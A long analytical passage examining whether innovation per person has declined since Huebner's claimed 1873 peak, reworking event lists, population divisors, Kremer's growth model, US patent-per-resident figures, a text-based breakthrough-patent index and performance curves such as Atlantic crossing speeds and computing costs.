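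The psychologist Michael Woodley (2012) found a correlation of 0.865 between Huebner's rate and a rate from Murray's data, where 1 would be perfect agreement. His paper, *The social and scientific temporal correlates of genotypic intelligence and the Flynn effect*, mainly argues that innovation has followed the rise and fall of inherited intelligence in Western populations. Kaplinski (2013), in a journal-club presentation under the same title, reports that the comparison covers 50 decades.

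The Adam Smith Institute's *Are we innovating less?* lists two further comparisons and concludes that Huebner's result "seems quite robust". An index made from Isaac Asimov's *Chronology of Science and Discovery* correlates with Huebner's at 0.853. Woodley's other index uses the same Bunch and Hellemans events as Huebner's but divides them by the population of developed countries, so it tests the choice of population but not the choice of events.

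A correlation of 0.865 sounds like strong support for a peak and decline, but most of the 50 decades come before Huebner's peak. Any two series that climb for four centuries will correlate well. Huebner's smooth curve has a correlation of about 0.95 with a straight line that rises from 1455 to 1945 and never turns down. (A smooth curve is easier to match than real data, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable.)

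Woodley's own results call for similar caution. His estimates of inherited IQ, which rise until 1850 and then fall, correlate with Huebner's rate at 0.876 and 0.866, as strongly as Murray's list does. Kaplinski points out that no IQ data exist for people living between the fifteenth century and the middle of the nineteenth, so the early values come from a computer model. He also notes in his slides that neighboring decades aren't independent observations, which can inflate such correlations considerably.

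Correlation measures whether two series move together, not how far they move. According to the Adam Smith Institute, the Asimov index shows a roughly fivefold decline in innovation per person over a century. Huebner's rate fell by a little more than half between 1873 and the 1990s. Both lists show a decline, but its size differs by a factor of two.

Agreement between lists rules out some errors. If Bunch and Hellemans had made eccentric choices, their series wouldn't resemble Murray's or Asimov's. But agreement can't rule out an error that all the compilers make. If historians recorded every important event before 1900 but only half of those after it, because the later ones were too many and too specialized, lists made this way would agree and all show a false decline. Compilers also learn what is important from the same books, and Murray's method measures the emphasis of those books directly.

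Murray's data clearly show a possible shared bias. Cold Takes' *Supplement for "Where's today's Beethoven?"* ranks every combination of country and 50-year period by the number of significant people per million inhabitants, with the arts and sciences combined. All 68 combinations with at least one significant person per million are from ancient Greece or from Europe after 1400. Murray treats his scores as a measure of excellence, but Karnofsky treats them as a measure of critical acclaim, including any Western bias in that acclaim.

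### Karnofsky's per-person figures

In *Where's Today's Beethoven?*, Karnofsky plotted the number of acclaimed scientists from 1400 to 1950 in several ways, using Murray's data. The number rose both in total and relative to the population of the countries in the data. Weighting people by their degree of acclaim made little difference.

He found a decline only when he divided by "effective population", his estimate of how many people had the education and health to have a realistic chance of doing important work. He estimated it from literacy, urbanization, extreme poverty and university degrees, and for the years after 1930 from the number of researchers, capping the growth of the multiplier at 2 percent a year. He says effective population is very hard to estimate, but the decline doesn't depend on the details, because output per person was fairly constant and any adjustment for better education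 and health turns that into a decline.

*Scientific stagnation*, by contrast, reports that Murray himself found a peak in science per person in the late 1800s, close to Huebner's date. The same set of reference works can therefore yield either a nineteenth-century peak or a rise to 1950, depending on how the analyst adjusts for population.

Karnofsky favors the explanation that ideas are like ore in a mine, where the easiest to reach is taken first. After readers responded, he gave more weight to the biases of critics, particularly in the arts. He kept his original view for science and technology, partly because measures that don't depend on critics show a similar pattern there.

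### Testing the forecasts for 2018 and 2024

None of these lists can test Huebner's forecasts for specific dates. Murray's ends in 1950, the Asimov index dates from 1993, and Woodley's reworking uses the same book Huebner used. The milestone charts have at most one entry since 2003.

No list could confirm the 2018 forecast, because it is a percentage of an extrapolated limit. The 2024 forecast is testable in principle. It is for a rate below three events per billion people, which means fewer than about 24 events that year. The fitted curve implies 23, while a rate unchanged from its fitted 2004 level would have produced about 44. Counts this size vary by about five from chance alone, so a single year's count could distinguish 23 from 44 but could not show whether the rate had fallen below three.

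Hindsight is the harder problem, because Bunch and Hellemans had 130 years of it when they judged 1873, while anyone judging 2024 today has about two. A fairer test would judge each decade after a similar delay. Bunch and Hellemans assessed the 1990s in 2004, so someone compiling a list now could assess the 2010s by their standard after about the same delay. Huebner's curve predicts about 290 events for the 2010s, compared with about 380 for the 1990s.

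## Dividing by people, income or researchers

Whether innovation appears to have slowed depends on what the count of innovations is divided by, even when the list of innovations is the same. Huebner divides by world population, which measures the inventiveness of the average person. Dividing by the population of the countries that do most of the inventing leaves out people who never had much chance to take part. Dividing by the number of researchers gives the average researcher's yearly output. Huebner also uses a more unusual divisor, income per head, to argue that his choice of world population is conservative.

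### Income and education

Huebner argues that any divisor that grows faster than population produces a steeper fall than the one he reports. He gives world income per head as $850 in 1900 and $8,175 in 2000, in year-2000 international dollars, so it grew by a factor of 9.62, compared with 3.77 for population. The table applies these factors to his fitted counts of 25.6 events for 1900 and 36.2 for 2000. The last row adds to his comparison.

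| Divisor | Growth of the divisor, 1900 to 2000 | Change in the result |
|---|---|---|
| None (the innovation count) | | up 41% |
| World population | 3.77 times | down 62% |
| World income per head | 9.62 times | down 85% |
| Total world income | 36 times | down 96% |

Huebner's arithmetic is right, except for his remark that the income-based figure declined 2.55 times "more rapidly". That figure ends up 2.55 times lower, but its yearly rate of decline is only about twice as high (1.9 percent compared with 1.0 percent).

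Dividing by income per head is a problem because income per head is largely a result of past innovation. Suppose 25 innovations arrive every year, and each raises average income by 0.08 percent. Income then grows by 2 percent a year forever, so progress is steady and exponential. But income doubles every 35 years while the number of innovations stays at 25, so innovations divided by income per head halves every 35 years. This ratio would fall towards zero even with no limit on technology and no loss of inventiveness.

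Total income, which grew 36-fold, overstates the growth in research effort. A richer world can afford more research, but research spending mostly buys people's time, which costs more as incomes rise. If researchers' pay rises as fast as income per head, a constant share of total income pays for a number of researchers that grows only as fast as population. The 9.62-fold rise in income per head then cancels out, and the fall is again 62 percent.

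Huebner made a similar argument about education. He had no historical figures for world education spending, so he reasoned from income. If education's share of income had stayed constant, dividing by education spending per head would give the same 85 percent fall as dividing by income per head. The fall would be as small as 62 percent only if that share had shrunk by a factor of 2.55. He thought this unlikely because schooling expanded almost everywhere, and in the United States the share rose from 3.3 percent in the 1949–50 school year to 7.7 percent in 2001–02.

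American education spending per head, adjusted for inflation, grew by a factor of 6.12 over those years. Growth in average income, which mostly means better-paid teachers, accounts for a factor of about 2.6. The remaining factor of 2.3 comes from an increase in the share of resources that went to education. Huebner is therefore right that accounting for education makes the decline look worse, though by less than the dollar figures suggest. A larger share of people had schooling in 2000 than in 1900, so on his count, output per educated person must have fallen by more than output per person.

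### The population of the inventing countries

Huebner tested his claim only against divisors that grow faster than world population, though others grow more slowly. He acknowledged a problem with dividing by world population, saying that many people live in poor countries with fast-growing populations and contribute little to technology. He said his figures for patents per US resident avoid this problem.

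Suppose 0.4 billion people live in countries that produce 60 events a year per billion inhabitants, and the rest of the world produces none. In a world of 1.6 billion people, the worldwide innovation rate is 15 events a year per billion. If only the other countries grow, until the world has 6 billion people, the rate falls to 4, a drop of almost three quarters, although every inventor is as productive as before.

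Real figures allow a rough version of this calculation. Michael Kremer's *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993) puts Europe's population at 390 million in 1900 and 635 million in 1975. The United States grew from about 76 million people to 216 million in the same period. Assuming steady growth between Kremer's world figures for 1970 and 1980, the world had 4.05 billion people in 1975. With that population, Huebner's formula gives 40.8 events.

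| | 1900 | 1975 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted count (events per year) | 25.6 | 40.8 | up 59% |
| Per billion people in the world | 15.7 | 10.1 | down 36% |
| Per billion people in Europe | 66 | 64 | down 2% |
| Per billion people in Europe and the United States | 55 | 48 | down 13% |

The table counts every event as coming from the countries in the divisor, which is only approximately true. Japan was contributing by 1975, and including it would make the fall in the last row slightly larger. But most of the 36 percent fall comes from the drop in Europe and the United States' combined share of world population, from 29 percent to 21 percent.

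The fitted count falls by 11 percent between 1975 and 2000, so dividing it by any growing population gives a decline over that period. Even if Europe and the United States had gained nobody after 1975, their output per head would have been 23 percent lower in 2000 than in 1900. A decline therefore remains, but it could be less than half the size of the one Huebner reports. His divisor gives a smaller decline than income or education would, but a larger one than the population of the inventing countries would.

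In *Innovation and Development over the (Very) Long Run*, Buera, Kornejew and colleagues (2026) used a language model to identify 54,079 technological innovations in English Wikipedia, from prehistory to 1999, and record when and where each one first worked. Over the last three centuries, one or two countries with less than 10 percent of the world's population have accounted for half of its innovations. People in those countries therefore produced at least nine times as many innovations per head as people elsewhere.

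Trends differ widely between countries. Britain had extraordinarily high innovation per head during and after the first Industrial Revolution, and has stagnated since. Germany and France declined after the Second World War, while the United States has risen for more than two centuries. A single world rate averages all of these with countries that contribute almost nothing. The changing mix of countries doesn't fully explain the decline in the world rate, because innovation per head also fell within some countries.

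The Wikipedia data conflict with Huebner's. Buera and colleagues also divide by world population, but their rate rises well into the twentieth century and levels off only after 1950, when population began growing as fast as the count. Part of the difference must come from what each list includes. The Wikipedia list leaves out scientific theories and minor product versions, while Bunch and Hellemans include scientific discoveries and count dozens of shuttle events.

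Recency bias may explain some of the rest, since Wikipedia's writers know the technology of their own lifetimes best. Buera and colleagues checked their list against patent applications and found that English-speaking countries don't get systematically more entries than their patents would predict. But that check compares countries between 1960 and 1999, so it can't show whether Wikipedia covers 1850 as thoroughly as 1950, and the trend depends on that.

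### Who counts as an innovator

In his 2005 comment on Huebner's paper, Modis discusses the argument that people who produce innovations are a shrinking share of the world's population. The argument is probably Modis's own, since Huebner says only that the proportion of innovative people varies over time, but the comment's one-sentence abstract doesn't make this clear.

The innovation-producing share of the world's population has fallen, from 29 to 21 percent, if it means people who live in the historically inventive countries. If it means full-time researchers, who were rare in 1900 and now number in the millions, the share has risen steeply. Dividing by researchers would therefore make Huebner's decline much steeper than the one he reports. Buera and colleagues note that counts of researchers exist only for recent decades and some countries, so nobody can extend that comparison back to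 1873.

World population is still a reasonable divisor for measuring how much talent goes unused. If billions of people gained schooling and communications but added few entries to the list, the falling rate reflects a serious waste of talent, but it isn't evidence that inventions are running out or that inventors have reached the limits of their brains.

### Why ideas don't need dividing

Huebner compared his rate to gross domestic product per head. The comparison fails because ideas are what economists call non-rival, meaning that one person's use of an idea doesn't use it up. A country with twice as many people needs twice as many loaves of bread, but everyone can use the same baking method. Kremer traces the point to the economists Kenneth Arrow and Paul Romer, who observed that the cost of inventing a technology doesn't depend on how many people will use it.

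The benefits of innovation should be measured by the total count. If the yearly count doubles while population triples, the rate per person falls, but everyone can potentially use twice as many new things each year. Dividing by population makes sense only for comparing innovation with the human effort that went into it.

Non-rivalry explains why countries can grow rich without inventing much. Kremer's example is Belgium, which is richer than Zaire (now the Democratic Republic of the Congo) because its skills and institutions let it use technology invented elsewhere. In Buera and colleagues' data, Australia, Canada and Spain have always had few innovations per head but reached good incomes, and Japan's income per head grew about elevenfold in the second half of the twentieth century with only modest innovation at home.

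However, access to ideas is very unequal. When the leading country innovates more, incomes elsewhere tend to rise in the following years, but by much less in the poorest quarter of countries than in the richest. Buera and colleagues estimate that barriers to adopting foreign technology explain nearly nine tenths of the differences in income per head between countries by 1900. Ideas can in principle be shared for free, but using them may take schooling, capital and legal permission that many people lack.

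### Kremer's model

Non-rivalry implies that a larger population should speed up technology, because it contains more potential inventors and everyone can use what they find. Kremer built this into a model of human history. Let A be the level of technology and p the population. Output depends on both, and on a fixed amount of land, so income per head is

y = A × p^(α − 1)

where α is a constant between 0 and 1. Since α − 1 is negative, more people on the same land means less income each. Kremer then adopts Thomas Malthus's assumption that population grows until income per head falls back to a fixed level. Better technology therefore leads to more people instead of richer people. If α is two thirds, a 1 percent improvement in technology supports 3 percent more people.

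The remaining assumption is that each person has the same chance of inventing something, whatever the size of the population. Writing g for research productivity per person, this gives

growth rate of technology = g × p

growth rate of population = g × p / (1 − α)

A population that doubles therefore also grows twice as fast, which is much faster than exponential growth.

This result undermines Huebner's premise that the innovation rate must rise exponentially if technology has no limit. In Kremer's model, technology has no limit and its growth accelerates, yet the number of inventions per person stays constant, so Huebner's plot would be a flat line. The rate per person could even fall without slowing technology, as long as population grew faster than the rate fell.

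### How well the model fits history

Kremer compared population with its growth rate for 37 periods going back a million years. Each additional billion people was associated with about half a percentage point more annual growth, and population explained 92 percent of the variation in growth rates. Growth averaged less than 0.001 percent a year before 10,000 BC, 0.07 percent between the years 1 and 1600, and 2 percent in the 1960s. The early population figures are rough estimates, but random errors in them would tend to weaken the relationship, and he found the same relationship in three other data sets.

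He also found a natural experiment. When the ice age ended, around 10,000 BC, rising seas cut the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and tiny Flinders Island off from one another. The larger regions had more people, so the model predicts that they would have made more progress by 1500. The Old World had indeed made the most, followed by the Americas, Australia and then Tasmania, whose people had lost the ability to make bone tools. The inhabitants of Flinders Island died out. If population had no effect, the chance of the five regions falling in this order would be 1 in 120.

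Five regions are a small sample, and they differed in more than size. In a debate hosted by Econlib (2012), the science writer Matt Ridley argued that as populations grow, their size matters less than how well connected people are. The natural experiment can't separate the effects of size and connectedness, because the biggest regions also had the most people in contact with one another.

The population record can also be interpreted in other ways. Hanson (2000) modelled world output as a sum of four exponential growth modes, each faster than the one before, and matched the data with an average error below 2 percent. In this model, growth sped up in a few distinct transitions instead of rising smoothly with population. Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, agrees that more people produce more ideas, which then support more people. But in his simulation, the largest factor in the transition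 to modern growth is a rise in the share of output that goes to inventors. If so, research productivity per person depends on institutions as well as human ability.

### What slower population growth implies

An equation of Kremer's type can't hold forever. In 1960, three electrical engineers extrapolated one and concluded, presumably as a joke, that the world's population would become infinite on Friday, November 13, 2026. Korotayev (2005) dates the end of the faster-than-exponential trend to the 1960s. In a fuller version of his model, Kremer allows population to respond to income with a delay. Technology eventually improves faster than population can grow, so people become richer and have fewer children.

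The effect on technology depends on how strongly existing technology helps people invent more. Kremer uses a general equation proposed by Jones:

increase in technology per year = g × p^ψ × A^φ

The constant ψ measures how strongly research output responds to the number of people, and φ measures how strongly it responds to existing technology. If φ is 1, research output is proportional to existing technology, and a constant population produces steady exponential growth. Kurzweil's basic equation makes the same assumption about knowledge. Under this assumption, acceleration comes only from growing spending on computing in Kurzweil's model and only from growing population in Kremer's.

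If φ is greater than 1, technology accelerates even with a constant population, which would be accelerating returns in the strongest sense. Kremer rejects this possibility because the growth rate would then rise by larger and larger amounts. Growth in income per head rose by 1.5 points over the nineteenth century, from 0.5 to 2 percent a year, but it didn't rise by more than that in the twentieth.

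If φ is less than 1, technology can grow at a steady percentage rate only while population grows. Technology's long-run growth rate is ψ × n / (1 − φ), where n is the population growth rate. Kremer estimates φ at 2/5 and ψ at 6/5 by assuming that technology grows 2 percent a year and population 1 percent a year in the economies that do the research. With those values, technology grows twice as fast as population in the long run, and if population stops growing, technology's growth rate eventually falls to zero.

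If population stayed constant for a century, technology's growth would fall gradually from 2 percent to about 0.9 percent a year. Technology would then be at 3.7 times its starting level, compared with 7.4 times if growth had stayed at 2 percent. Progress would never stop, and the equation sets no limit on what people can invent. A slowdown after population growth peaks is therefore not a sign that the world is running out of innovations, which Huebner's economic limit would require.

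Charles Kenny, an economist at the Center for Global Development, argues in *The Ultimate Resource is Peaking* (2023) that this slowdown has begun. He adds education to Kremer's account, proposing that as technology advances, the number of people matters less and their schooling matters more, until extra schooling also brings diminishing returns. He expects population to peak and education to level off, so that technology keeps advancing but much more slowly. He acknowledges that he relies heavily on productivity figures and patent counts, which miss many of technology's effects on well-being.

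Kenny's main remedy is to give far more people the opportunity to innovate. Based on the figures above, if everyone alive in 2024 had produced listed innovations at the 1975 rate for Europe and the United States, the world would have made about 390 that year, compared with the 23 that Huebner's curve implies. The real gain would be smaller, because many of the new inventors would duplicate one another's work and some would find the easier ideas already taken.

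## Patents per person

Huebner's second series uses patents instead of listed events. He divided the number of patents the US Patent Office issued each year to US residents by the US population, and plotted ten-year averages from 1790 to 1999. This rate, which he calls the rate of invention, peaked in 1916, 43 years after his innovation rate. It has declined overall since then, despite an upswing in the 1990s.

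He thought patents avoided two weaknesses of the event list. Patents can be counted exactly, while choosing important events takes judgment. The patent series also avoids the problem with dividing by world population, because it compares the number of patents granted to Americans with the U.S. population.

Huebner took the plot as further evidence of an economic limit because it looks more like a bell curve than an exponential. He judged this by eye, without fitting a curve as he had for the events.

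Anyone can rebuild the series from official figures. *U.S. Patent Activity* (2008), from the US Patent and Trademark Office, is a later edition of the table Huebner used. It lists yearly grants for inventions (utility patents), designs and new plant varieties, along with the number that went to foreign residents. The last column below is the total of the three kinds, minus the foreign grants, divided by the Census Bureau's estimates of the US population.

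| Year | All grants | Grants to US residents | US population (millions) | Resident grants per million people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1885 | 24,055 | 22,506 | 56.7 | 397 |
| 1916 | 45,651 | 41,884 | 102.0 | 411 |
| 1932 | 56,448 | 49,072 | 124.8 | 393 |
| 1947 | 22,293 | 20,676 | 144.1 | 143 |
| 1979 | 52,104 | 32,646 | 225.1 | 145 |
| 1999 | 168,637 | 93,759 | 279.0 | 336 |
| 2001 | 183,491 | 98,317 | 285.0 | 345 |
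| 2007 | 182,393 | 93,385 | 301.2 | 310 |

Patents per person peaked in 1916, as Huebner says, but the rate was only 3 percent lower in 1885 and 4 percent lower in 1932. The average for each decade from the 1880s to the 1930s was between 307 and 359. So the top of the "bell" is a sixty-year plateau, and the date 1916 doesn't mean much. After 1932 the rate fell by almost two thirds in fifteen years.

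### Smart's recount

In his 2005 review of Huebner's paper, John Smart used more recent data from the Patent Office and the Census Bureau. He used different official patent tables and found patents per person "back up to 95% of the 1914 peak". He said he didn't know why Huebner's graph stopped at an average for 1990 to 1999.

Most of the disagreement comes from using ten-year averages. The rate rose from 211 patents per million people in 1990 to 336 in 1999, and more than half of that rise came in 1998. The decade's average was 256, or 71 percent of the 1910s average, while the 1999 rate was 94 percent of it. Bailey reported that Huebner's rate was back to 75 percent of its 1915 level "in 1999", so he probably mistook the last ten-year average for a single year's figure.

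Smart's 95 percent seems to come from the opposite mistake, comparing one good recent year with a ten-year average, which makes the recent year look better. The rate in each year from 2000 to 2003 was 94 to 96 percent of the average for the 1910s, whose midpoint falls between 1914 and 1915, but 90 to 92 percent of the 1914 rate and 82 to 84 percent of the 1916 rate.

Huebner could have shown more of the recovery. His reference list cites the 1790–2001 edition of the table, so he had the figures for 2000 and 2001, both higher than 1999. He presumably left them out because they didn't make a full decade.

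The patent rate also depends on which table is used. For 2001, FRED's *U.S. Granted Utility Patents Originating in All U.S. States, Territories, and Regions* (2021), published by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, gives 87,600 patents, or 307 per million people. Adding design and plant patents raises the rate to 345. Including patents granted to foreigners raises it to 644, well above the equivalent figure of 448 for 1916, and would give the mistaken impression that the rate had passed its old peak long before Huebner wrote.

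### Whether the peak still stands

After Smart's review the rate was lower, at 279 in 2005 and 310 in 2007, but it has since risen a great deal. The website Patent Librarian, using preliminary figures from the Patent Office, counted 318,849 utility patents, 30,872 design patents and 1,311 plant patents for 2017, or about 351,000 in all.

Those totals include patents granted to foreign residents. To match the 1916 rate in a country of 325 million, US residents needed about 133,600 of the 2017 patents, or 38 percent. They had received 51 percent in 2007. The foreign share had grown by only about four percentage points in the seven years before that. If it kept growing at the same pace, US residents received about 490 patents per million people in 2017, a fifth more than in 1916. The 1916 rate would still be the record only if the foreign share had risen from 49 to 62 percent in those ten years.

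Patents per person among Americans have almost certainly passed their 1916 peak. This series therefore no longer supports the bell curve Huebner saw in it, which would have kept falling after the peak. That doesn't show that Americans have become more inventive since 1916, because it is far from clear that a patent in 2017 represents as much invention as one did then.

### What a granted patent counts

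A simple count of patents gives each one equal weight, although their value varies widely. Economists are drawn to patents because they look like an objective record of invention. Zvi Griliches, an economist, called them "a mirage of wonderful plentitude and objectivity" in a desert of data in *Patent Statistics as Economic Indicators*, a survey first published in 1990 (Griliches, 1998). He still thought they were useful, but warned that the standard of novelty isn't very high and that many patents cover minor improvements of little value, while a few prove extremely valuable. Huebner's patent count, though exact, therefore has the same problem as his list of events.

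The patent count also depends on how fast the patent office works. In 1946 inventors filed 81,056 applications for utility patents, more than in any year since 1930, but the office granted only 21,805. In 1947 it granted 20,139, the fewest since 1894. The trough partly reflects a wartime collapse in filing, to about 45,000 applications in 1943, but grants reached their lowest point when inventors were already filing heavily again. Similarly, the rate was high in 1932 because the office was still granting patents from the earlier boom, though applications had dropped by a quarter in two years.

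More recent swings in utility patent grants are also poor evidence of how much people were inventing. Grants fell by a quarter in 1979, although applications were flat. They fell by an eighth in 2005 and rose by a fifth in 2006, while applications rose steadily through both years.

Griliches attributes most of the variation in grant rates to patent offices' procedures and resources. The US office approved 58 percent of domestic applications in 1965 and 72 percent in 1967. In the period he reviews, France granted over 90 percent until the mid-1970s and Germany only 35 percent. If an office approves a larger share of applications, the patent count rises with no change in what people invent.

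Delays in granting patents also shift the dates. According to the data site PatentWorld, the average wait between filing and grant reached 3.8 years in 2010. Moran's *Lies, damn lies and innovation* explains that the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development counts patents by date of invention because of such delays, even though this makes its tables look years out of date. Huebner counted by date of grant, which has little effect on ten-year averages but matters a good deal for a peak that he dates to a single year.

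Changes in the law can make patent counts from different periods incomparable. From 1793 until July 4, 1836, American officials registered patents without examining whether the invention was new. They issued 599 patents in the first half of 1836 and 103 in the second half, after a new law required examination. Huebner's plot therefore shows unexamined patents for those 43 years and examined patents afterward, although the early numbers are too small to affect the plot's later shape.

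Later changes probably had the opposite effect. Inventors became able to patent computer programs, and in 1982 Congress sent patent appeals to a single court that proved friendlier to patent owners. Companies also collect patents to block competitors or to have something to trade when they are sued. Applications for utility patents, including those from abroad, nearly quadrupled between 1985 and 2007, from 117,006 to 456,154, while the US population grew by about a quarter. Some of that increase came from new invention, but it is hard to believe that all of it did.

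A rate of patents per American must exclude patents granted to foreign residents, who received 8 percent of US patents in 1916 and 49 percent in 2007. But this separation is imprecise because the Patent Office assigns each patent to the country where the first-named inventor lives. An invention by an American and a German counts as wholly American or wholly German, depending on the order of the names.

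Many innovations never reach the patent office. The economist Petra Moser studied two nineteenth-century world's fairs and found that the patent system can influence which industries innovate, according to the World Economic Forum's *What's next for the future of American innovation?* (2018). If so, a shift in the economy towards industries that patent heavily would raise the patent count even if total invention stayed the same. Most basic scientific discoveries fall outside the patent system. Discoveries such as Isaac Newton's calculus raise Huebner's first series but could not have entered his second, which counts patents.

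War and a slow patent office explain part of the earlier decline in patents per person, and software and strategic filing explain part of the recovery since the 1980s. Anyone who discounts the recovery because patents became easier to get should be equally skeptical of the decline.

### Breakthrough patents

Counting only important patents is one way around the problem that patents are unequal. Economists usually measure a patent's importance by how often later patents cite it, and newer measures of how disruptive an invention is also rely on citations. But the US patent office recorded citations consistently only after 1947, so citation counts can understate the importance of earlier patents. Alexander Graham Bell's 1876 telephone patent, for example, had received only ten citations by March 2018.

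*Measuring Technological Innovation over the Long Run* (Kelly, Papanikolaou and colleagues, 2021) uses the text of over nine million US patents to build an index of innovation from 1840 to 2010. A patent counts as important if its wording resembles that of few earlier patents and many later ones.

The first step is to decide which words matter. Each word in a patent gets a weight, which is its share of the patent's text multiplied by a measure of how rare it was at the time:

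rarity of a word = log [earlier patents / (1 + earlier patents that contain the word)]

Kelly and colleagues measure how common a phrase is using only earlier patents. The usual method uses the whole collection, which gives too little weight to phrases that later spread. Nikola Tesla's 1888 patent for an electric motor was among the first to use the phrase "alternating current". Tens of thousands of later patents used it too, so the usual method would treat the phrase as common and uninformative, even though its spread is what made the patent important.

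They then compare patents in pairs. For each pair they use the rarity of words at the date of the earlier patent, and they calculate a similarity, ρ, that runs from 0 (no words in common) to 1 (the same words in the same proportions). Next they add up each patent's similarities in both directions:

backward similarity = sum of ρ with patents filed in the five years before

forward similarity = sum of ρ with patents filed in a set number of years after

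importance = forward similarity / backward similarity

A patent with a forward similarity of 60 and a backward similarity of 20 scores 3. A patent with the same forward similarity but a backward similarity of 60 scores 1, because its field was already busy. Tesla's motor patent is of the first type, and a 1990 General Motors patent for an alternating current ignition system is of the second. No earlier patent closely resembled Elias Howe's 1846 sewing machine patent, but sixteen filed in the next five years did.

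The last step is to classify the top tenth of patents by importance as breakthroughs. The cutoff has to apply to all years together, because a separate cutoff for each year would always select a tenth of that year's patents and could not be used to tell whether one period was better than another.

To check the method, Kelly and colleagues collected about 250 patents from various lists of historically significant patents. On average, these ranked above 74 percent of all patents, or 78 percent after adjusting for the year of issue, but the patents for pasteurization and Morse code ranked in the bottom fifth. In an online appendix, Kelly and colleagues also compared the breakthrough index with productivity. After 1948, a rise of one standard deviation in the index was associated, after some delay, with annual productivity growth about half a percentage point faster, even after controlling for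 patents per person. This is good evidence that the text measure captures something a plain count misses.

The index, scaled by the US population, has three high periods. The first came during the second Industrial Revolution, in the middle and late nineteenth century, with electricity and transportation prominent in the 1880s. The second was the 1920s and 1930s, led by chemicals and electricity, and the third began after 1980 with computers and communications. Breakthroughs were scarcer in the years around the First World War and in the decades after the Second.

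This partly fits Huebner's account. His fitted innovation rate peaks in 1873, during the first wave. But his patent peak of 1916 falls between two waves, when Americans took out many patents but few were breakthroughs by this measure. The conflict is sharpest between 1980 and 2000, when Huebner's fitted innovation rate drops by about a third while breakthrough patents per person rise.

The comparison with later patents has one advantage over a historian's list. It measures every patent's influence over the same number of years, so a patent from 1990 is judged with as much hindsight as one from 1890. However, it scores inventions too low if their effects are slow to appear.

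The third wave is nevertheless the most open to doubt. Forward similarity is a sum, so it grows with the number of patents filed later. If 100,000 patents precede an invention and 200,000 follow it, an ordinary patent scores 2. More patents will therefore look like breakthroughs when filing is growing, and filing grew very fast after 1985. Subtracting each year's average score removes this effect, but it also removes any real difference in average importance between years. Kelly and colleagues themselves warn that a field which starts patenting more, such as software, may appear influential because its later patents resemble its earlier ones.

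The calculation also divides patents granted to both Americans and foreigners, nine million in all, by the American population alone. The foreign share of grants rose from 8 percent to almost half, so some of the last wave reflects Japanese and European inventors. The wave would be smaller under Huebner's definition, which excludes foreign inventors.

The threshold for a breakthrough is also lower than his. A tenth of several million patents is several hundred thousand, while his list has 7,198 events. Both findings could be right if the number of solid, influential inventions per person recovered but the number of events that get into a history book did not.

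### Raw, per-person and quality-adjusted counts

Kurzweil and Huebner drew on the same Patent Office table. *U.S. Patents Granted*, a chart from Kurzweil's 2005 book, plots the raw number of utility patents on a logarithmic scale, without dividing by population or subtracting foreign grants. The number grew unevenly, though its overall rise from 884 in 1850 to 157,494 in 2000 can look exponential. Growth averaged 6.9 percent a year from 1850 to 1900, 1.1 percent from 1900 to 1950 and 2.6 percent from 1950 to 2000. Even the raw count, the measure most favorable to accelerating returns, grew fastest in the nineteenth century.

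Between 1916 and 2001, total US patent grants quadrupled and grants to US residents rose by a factor of 2.3, while grants per resident fell by 16 percent. In 2001, patenting was therefore booming by total grants but still below its peak per resident. By 2017, grants per resident were no longer below that peak.

The breakthrough index rises and falls in waves, so it supports neither a single peak followed by a long decline nor steady acceleration. Three waves are too few to tell whether each is bigger than the last for reasons that will continue.

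The per-person series does not closely match either of the two cases Huebner wanted to distinguish. If innovation had an economic limit, the rate should not have recovered from its postwar trough and passed its old high. Huebner expected output per person to rise exponentially if there were no limit, but the rate grew from 397 patents per million people in 1885 to roughly 490 in 2017, an average of less than 0.2 percent a year. If patents became easier to get over that time, the true figure is lower still.

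## Measuring performance instead of counting innovations

Event lists and patent counts both depend on someone deciding what to count. Eric Drexler, an engineer whose ideas helped to found nanotechnology, told Adler that tracking capabilities such as transport speed, data bandwidth and the cost of computation would measure technology's history more directly. He added, "Some have followed exponential trends, some have not."

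Performance curves suit Kurzweil's argument better than counts of inventions. A plot of computations per dollar shows the quantity that should grow exponentially in his model, while a count shows only something that might contribute to that growth. A curve also captures gradual improvements, including those inside machines, which Smart thinks chroniclers miss. It needs no population figure, because a computer that does twice as much for the same price is twice as good however many people are alive.

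### Speed, bandwidth and the cost of computing

Among Drexler's examples, transport speed is the least favorable to Kurzweil. AI Impacts collected records of the fastest known Atlantic crossings by vehicles that could carry a person. The table gives some of them.

| Year | Vehicle | Speed (knots) |
|---|---|---|
| 1493 | Columbus's ships, second voyage | 5.8 |
| 1884 | Steamship Oregon | 18.6 |
| 1919 | Converted bomber, first non-stop flight | 106 |
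| 1945 | Lockheed Constellation | 288 |
| 1973 | Concorde | 1,035 |
| 1974 | SR-71 spy plane | 1,569 |

Between 1884 and 1974 the record rose 84-fold, or about 5 percent a year. No aircraft has beaten the 1974 time. If the trend had continued, the record would have reached about 18,000 knots in 2024, faster than a satellite in low orbit.

Long-distance flight times halved between the 1930s and the early 1960s and have stayed about the same since, according to The Conversation's *Air travel is in a rut*. The fastest passenger flights became slower when airlines retired Concorde in 2003. *Why your flight could take longer in the future* (Robson, 2025) reports a University of Cambridge study that found flying about 15 percent slower would cut fuel use by 5 to 7 percent and add some 50 minutes to a transatlantic flight.

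That proposal suggests the curve stopped because speed was no longer what people most wanted from aircraft. Commenters on the *Review of Kurzweil, 'The Singularity is Near'* made the same point about the SR-71, whose job satellites took over, and about cars, which became much safer without becoming much faster. A flat curve can mean that engineers are working on something else, so a single curve, whether flat or steep, is weak evidence of how fast a whole field is advancing.

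Bandwidth grew more smoothly. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in telecommunications performance* (2020) examined bandwidth multiplied by distance from 1840 to 2015, and total bandwidth across the Atlantic from 1956 to 2018. Neither series contains a jump equal to more than ten years of earlier progress, though the group has since warned that the page has errors it hasn't yet corrected. By comparison, the first non-stop Atlantic flight was equal to about 350 years of progress at the previous pace.

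The cost of computing is the strongest of the three examples for Kurzweil, and the broad surveys of technology show how unusual it is.

### The spread of improvement rates

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, assembled cost records for 62 technologies, each covering 10 to 39 years. They found that many technologies, including beer and offshore gas pipelines, get exponentially cheaper like computers, but far more slowly.

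*How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) used a similar collection of 66 technologies. The table shows some of its estimates, converted to yearly percentages after inflation.

| Technology | Average yearly fall in cost | Time for cost to halve |
|---|---|---|
| DNA sequencing | 57% | 10 months |
| Hard disk drives | 44% | 14 months |
| Transistors | 39% | 17 months |
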